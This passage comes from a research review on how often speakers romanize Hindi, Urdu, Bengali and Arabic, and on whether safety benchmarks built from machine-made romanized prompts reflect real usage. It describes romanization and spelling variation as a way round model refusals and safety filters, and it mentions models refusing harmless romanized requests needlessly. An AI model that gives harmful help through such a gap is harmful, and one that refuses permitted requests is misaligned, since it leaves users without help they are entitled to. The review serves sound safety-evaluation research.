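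In an earlier collection, from *Sentiment Analysis on Bangla and Romanized Bangla Text* (2016), 2,639 of 9,337 posts (28%) are romanized. The researchers deliberately included romanized text because earlier collections had left it out, so the figure isn't a reliable baseline for measuring change.

The most useful recent evidence on Arabizi comes from a survey that Keleg and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. They asked people about their habits rather than counting messages. In Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia, respondents were divided between those who found Arabizi useful only in limited situations and those who preferred it to Arabic script. A few typed Arabic only in Arabizi. In Egypt and Algeria, most respondents thought it had limited uses, but the Algerians relied on it more than the Egyptians did.

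The researchers recruited people through social media, personal contacts and mailing lists for language researchers, and they stress that the results don't represent whole countries. Their survey shows that habits differ between Arabic-speaking countries, but it can't establish what share of all Arabic speakers write this way.

### What people type to chatbots

Text messages and comments are only indirect evidence about chatbots, since people may write differently to a machine. The largest set of chatbot questions comes from Nepal. Between October 2023 and February 2024, field workers held sessions where people could ask a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 about sexual and reproductive health. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues analyzed 14,132 of the questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026). They found that 84.2% were in Nepali and that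 people mostly used Latin letters, but they give no exact share for each script.

The organizers asked people to write in Nepali, so the 84.2% doesn't show how many would have chosen Nepali over English. But people could choose the script, and they mostly typed in Latin letters even though the chatbot mostly replied in Devanagari. Some switched to English when the chatbot handled their questions badly.

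The evidence for Urdu is weaker. Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, held workshops with 30 college women in Lahore to plan a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health. Support for Roman Urdu was one of the main requirements to emerge. Thirteen women then tried the chatbot for two weeks and sent 403 messages. The study shows demand for Roman Urdu in a chatbot, but not what share of Urdu speakers' messages to chatbots is romanized.

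Logs from general-purpose chatbots would be better evidence, but no developer appears to have published the share of romanized messages in Hindi, Arabic, Urdu or Bengali. Keleg and colleagues write that researchers still need to study how much Arabic speakers use Arabizi with language models.

### Where "hundreds of millions" comes from

Papers on romanized text often begin with a very large number. Sharma and colleagues open *The Invisible Gap* by stating that hundreds of millions of Indians type this way, but cite no count. As evidence, they repeat the 83% and 73% from *Script Gap*, which describe messages to one health service. Gharami and colleagues write that billions of romanized words reach language models each day, but cite no measurement.

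It is plausible that hundreds of millions of people sometimes romanize their language. Gharami and colleagues put the number of Hindi speakers at about 609 million, so if only a third of them typed in Latin letters, that would be about 200 million people. But that total includes children and people who rarely type, and nobody has measured what fraction of speakers romanize. "Hundreds of millions" is therefore a guess, and it doesn't estimate how many people romanize when they use chatbots.

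### Keyboards and voice input

Phones now have keyboards for all four languages, which could make romanization less common. The Arabic survey partly supports this. In all five countries that Keleg and colleagues studied closely, more respondents had reduced their use of Arabizi since they began texting than had increased it. The decline was clearest in Egypt, where ten of about 33 respondents had stopped using it and another eight had never used it. In each of the other four countries, at most one person had stopped.

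But most respondents were between 24 and 44, and younger people may differ. Keleg and colleagues cite a 2024 thesis that found that Arabizi was widely used among Egyptians aged 17 to 23, especially those who had attended national and international schools.

Better keyboards also remove only one reason for using Arabizi. When respondents explained their views, they most often cited faster typing as an advantage, followed by not having to change keyboards when mixing Arabic with another language. Some Arabic speakers who grew up abroad can't read Arabic script.

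There is no sign of a similar decline in Hindi, though the evidence is thin. Gharami and colleagues cite a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share who preferred Hinglish rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. Hinglish here means Hindi mixed with English, so the increase could reflect more English words rather than more Latin letters. They also cite a 2014 study in which 93% of Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters. That study looked at social media content that mixed Hindi and English, where we would expect a high share of Latin letters, so the lower figure of 82% on WhatsApp does not show that romanization is declining.

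The effect of voice input is unknown. When someone dictates a message in Hindi, the software's settings determine the script, so a shift to dictation could increase or reduce the amount of romanized text.

### How researchers wrote the test prompts

The tests of romanized text differ in how closely their prompts resemble what people type.

| Method | Examples | Difference from ordinary typing |
|---|---|---|
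| Fixed table or strict scheme | Al Ghanim and colleagues (Arabic), Nawal and colleagues (Hindi) | Missing vowels, accented letters or capitals in the middle of words |
| Transliteration program | IndicJR (twelve South Asian languages) | Standardized spelling |
| Language or translation model | Zbib and colleagues (Arabic), *BanglaShield* (Bengali), paired prompts in *Script Gap* | Usually readable, but sometimes unnatural or changed in meaning |
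| Machine draft, then human editing | Jamil and Rafi (Urdu), Khan and Akter (Urdu) | Fewer irregular spellings |
| People's own messages | WhatsApp messages in *Script Gap*, Roman Urdu posts in Kara-Isitt and colleagues' study | None, but no matching version in native script |

None of the refusal tests used harmful requests that real users had typed in Latin letters. The studies in the last row used real text, but for medical triage and hate speech. Not using real requests is partly a trade-off, because real messages don't come in pairs that can be compared.

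Khan and Akter discarded sentences when their three reviewers couldn't agree that the romanized version was natural and accurate. This makes the remaining sentences more reliable, but may also have removed some of the ambiguous spellings that cause trouble in real messages.

### How natural the machine-made prompts are

Zbib and colleagues are among the few researchers who had people check whether romanized safety prompts read naturally. Two annotators checked 30 of the Arabizi prompts and 30 prompts in each of three other altered forms.

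| Form | Natural or mostly natural | Understandable but unnatural | Invalid or changed in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Levantine Arabic | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| Arabizi | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Arabic with deliberate errors | 22 | 6 | 2 |

The Arabizi prompts were judged less natural than those in the two dialects written in Arabic script, though most were still acceptable. With only 30 prompts, the true share of natural or mostly natural Arabizi could be from about 56% to 86%. Zbib and colleagues describe the prompts as controlled tests that don't represent what users naturally write.

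The two invalid prompts matter most for refusal rates, because a change in meaning can make a harmful request harmless. If the same proportion held for all 210 harmful prompts, about 14 would be invalid. Refusing none of those 14 would lower a model's refusal rate by at most about 7 percentage points. That could explain much of Llama's drop between standard Arabic and Arabizi, but only a small part of the drop for the two Qwen models.

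Whether model-written text looks natural also depends on the language. For *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of generated conversations in Indian languages, two or three people rated the overall quality of ten conversations in each language and script on a five-point scale. Romanized Bengali scored 3.4, against 4.25 for Bengali script. The gap was larger for Kannada, at 3.0 against 4.3. Hindi was the only one of nine languages to score higher when romanized, at 4.4 against 4.0.

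The native speakers in Sharma and colleagues' study also rated romanized Hindi above romanized Telugu and Kannada, so a test built from model-written prompts is probably more realistic in Hindi than in Kannada.

However, romanized text can seem as natural as native script, or more so. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), people rated sentences that mixed English with another language. They found the romanized versions much more natural for Urdu and Marathi, and about as natural for Bengali. For Hindi, they rated Devanagari slightly higher, but described Latin letters as the usual choice in informal Hindi mixed with English.

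### One spelling for each request

Real spelling varies more than the spelling in most test sets. Bilal and colleagues found 586 Roman Urdu words with more than one spelling in the students' messages. Most had two, but some had as many as 20. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* (2026) reports at least four spellings of the Bengali word for "good" in reviews on a Bangladeshi shopping site: valo, bhalo, balo and vhalo. A recommendation system that relied on the text ranked products much less accurately for customers who mostly wrote Banglish than for those who used Bengali script. That system was much simpler than a chatbot, but it shows how software can split what it learns about one word among several spellings.

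A safety test usually has only one romanized version of each request, so it can't show whether a model would refuse the request in one spelling and answer it in another. If refusals do vary with spelling, a model could have a high refusal rate on the test even though it would answer many of the same requests in some other ordinary spelling.

Researchers could test this without collecting harmful messages from real users, because spelling variation follows patterns. In the students' messages, about 62% of the changes between spellings added or dropped a letter, and about nine in ten of those letters were vowels, *h* or *n*. Swapping *e* and *i* was the most common replacement. A program could apply such changes at realistic rates, and native speakers could check the results.

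In Arabic, whether a romanized prompt looks natural depends on its wording as well as its spelling. When Keleg and colleagues collected sentences for people to write in Arabizi, they left out sentences in standard Arabic because the Arabizi versions would rarely look natural. Al Ghanim and colleagues romanized requests written in standard Arabic, so their prompts would not have looked like ordinary messages even with perfect spelling.

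Spelling also varies with where the writer lives. People from Egypt, Lebanon and Morocco who were shown several Arabizi versions of a sentence recognized more than 90% of those written by themselves or by others from their own country. A single conversion table for all of Arabic can't reproduce these regional differences. Keleg and colleagues conclude that developers should test their systems on text from speakers of several dialects.

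### Which way artificial prompts bias the results

Artificial prompts can bias the results in either direction. Models should misread strict romanization schemes more often than ordinary messages, because they have rarely seen those spellings, while text written by a language model is usually smoother than ordinary typing and should be easier for them to read correctly.

*Script Gap* has evidence of the second effect. Misreading caused a larger share of one model's errors on real romanized messages than on versions written by GPT-4o, and for Hindi and Punjabi, romanization hurt performance less on GPT-4o's versions than on the real messages. But the real messages had different content, so spelling may not explain all of the difference.

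Tests that use strict romanization schemes therefore probably overestimate how often ordinary users' spelling would make models stop refusing. They may also underestimate how often models would give harmful help, since in tests by Al Ghanim and colleagues, GPT-4 gave more harmful answers to prompts in the romanized forms it misunderstood less.

Tests with model-written prompts probably have the opposite bias. Models would misread real messages more often, so they might refuse less often but also give less useful answers to harmful requests. This applies best to models that read romanized text fairly well. *BanglaShield* suggests that ambiguous spelling may sometimes make a model treat an unsafe request as harmless, in which case messier spelling could increase harmful help instead.

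### Everyday users and people looking for a weak spot

Usage figures hardly matter when the concern is deliberate misuse. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards can write in a form that nobody uses in ordinary messages, so unnatural test prompts are less of a drawback for measuring this kind of misuse. The average result also matters less, because someone willing to try repeatedly needs only one version to succeed.

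For people who aren't trying to get around a model's refusals, the usage figures matter, at least for harmless requests. Romanized Hindi, Urdu and Bengali are ordinary ways of writing, and people who use them can get confused answers or needless refusals. Tests written only in native script would miss those problems.

It is much less clear how often people make harmful requests in romanized text. If they romanized harmful Hindi requests as often as the WhatsApp users romanized health questions, tests in Devanagari would represent fewer than one in five of those requests. But people adapt their writing to the reader. About 83% of the students Bilal and colleagues surveyed used Roman Urdu with some contacts and English with others. Someone with a harmful request might choose English because chatbots answer it better, or paste native-script text from a website.

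Chatbot developers could use their own logs to estimate how many unsafe messages are romanized. Counting only the messages that their safety filters flag would probably give too low a figure, because some filters miss more unsafe prompts when they are written in Latin letters, as two of those tested in *BanglaShield* did. Developers would also need people who read romanized text to check a random sample of the messages the filters let through.
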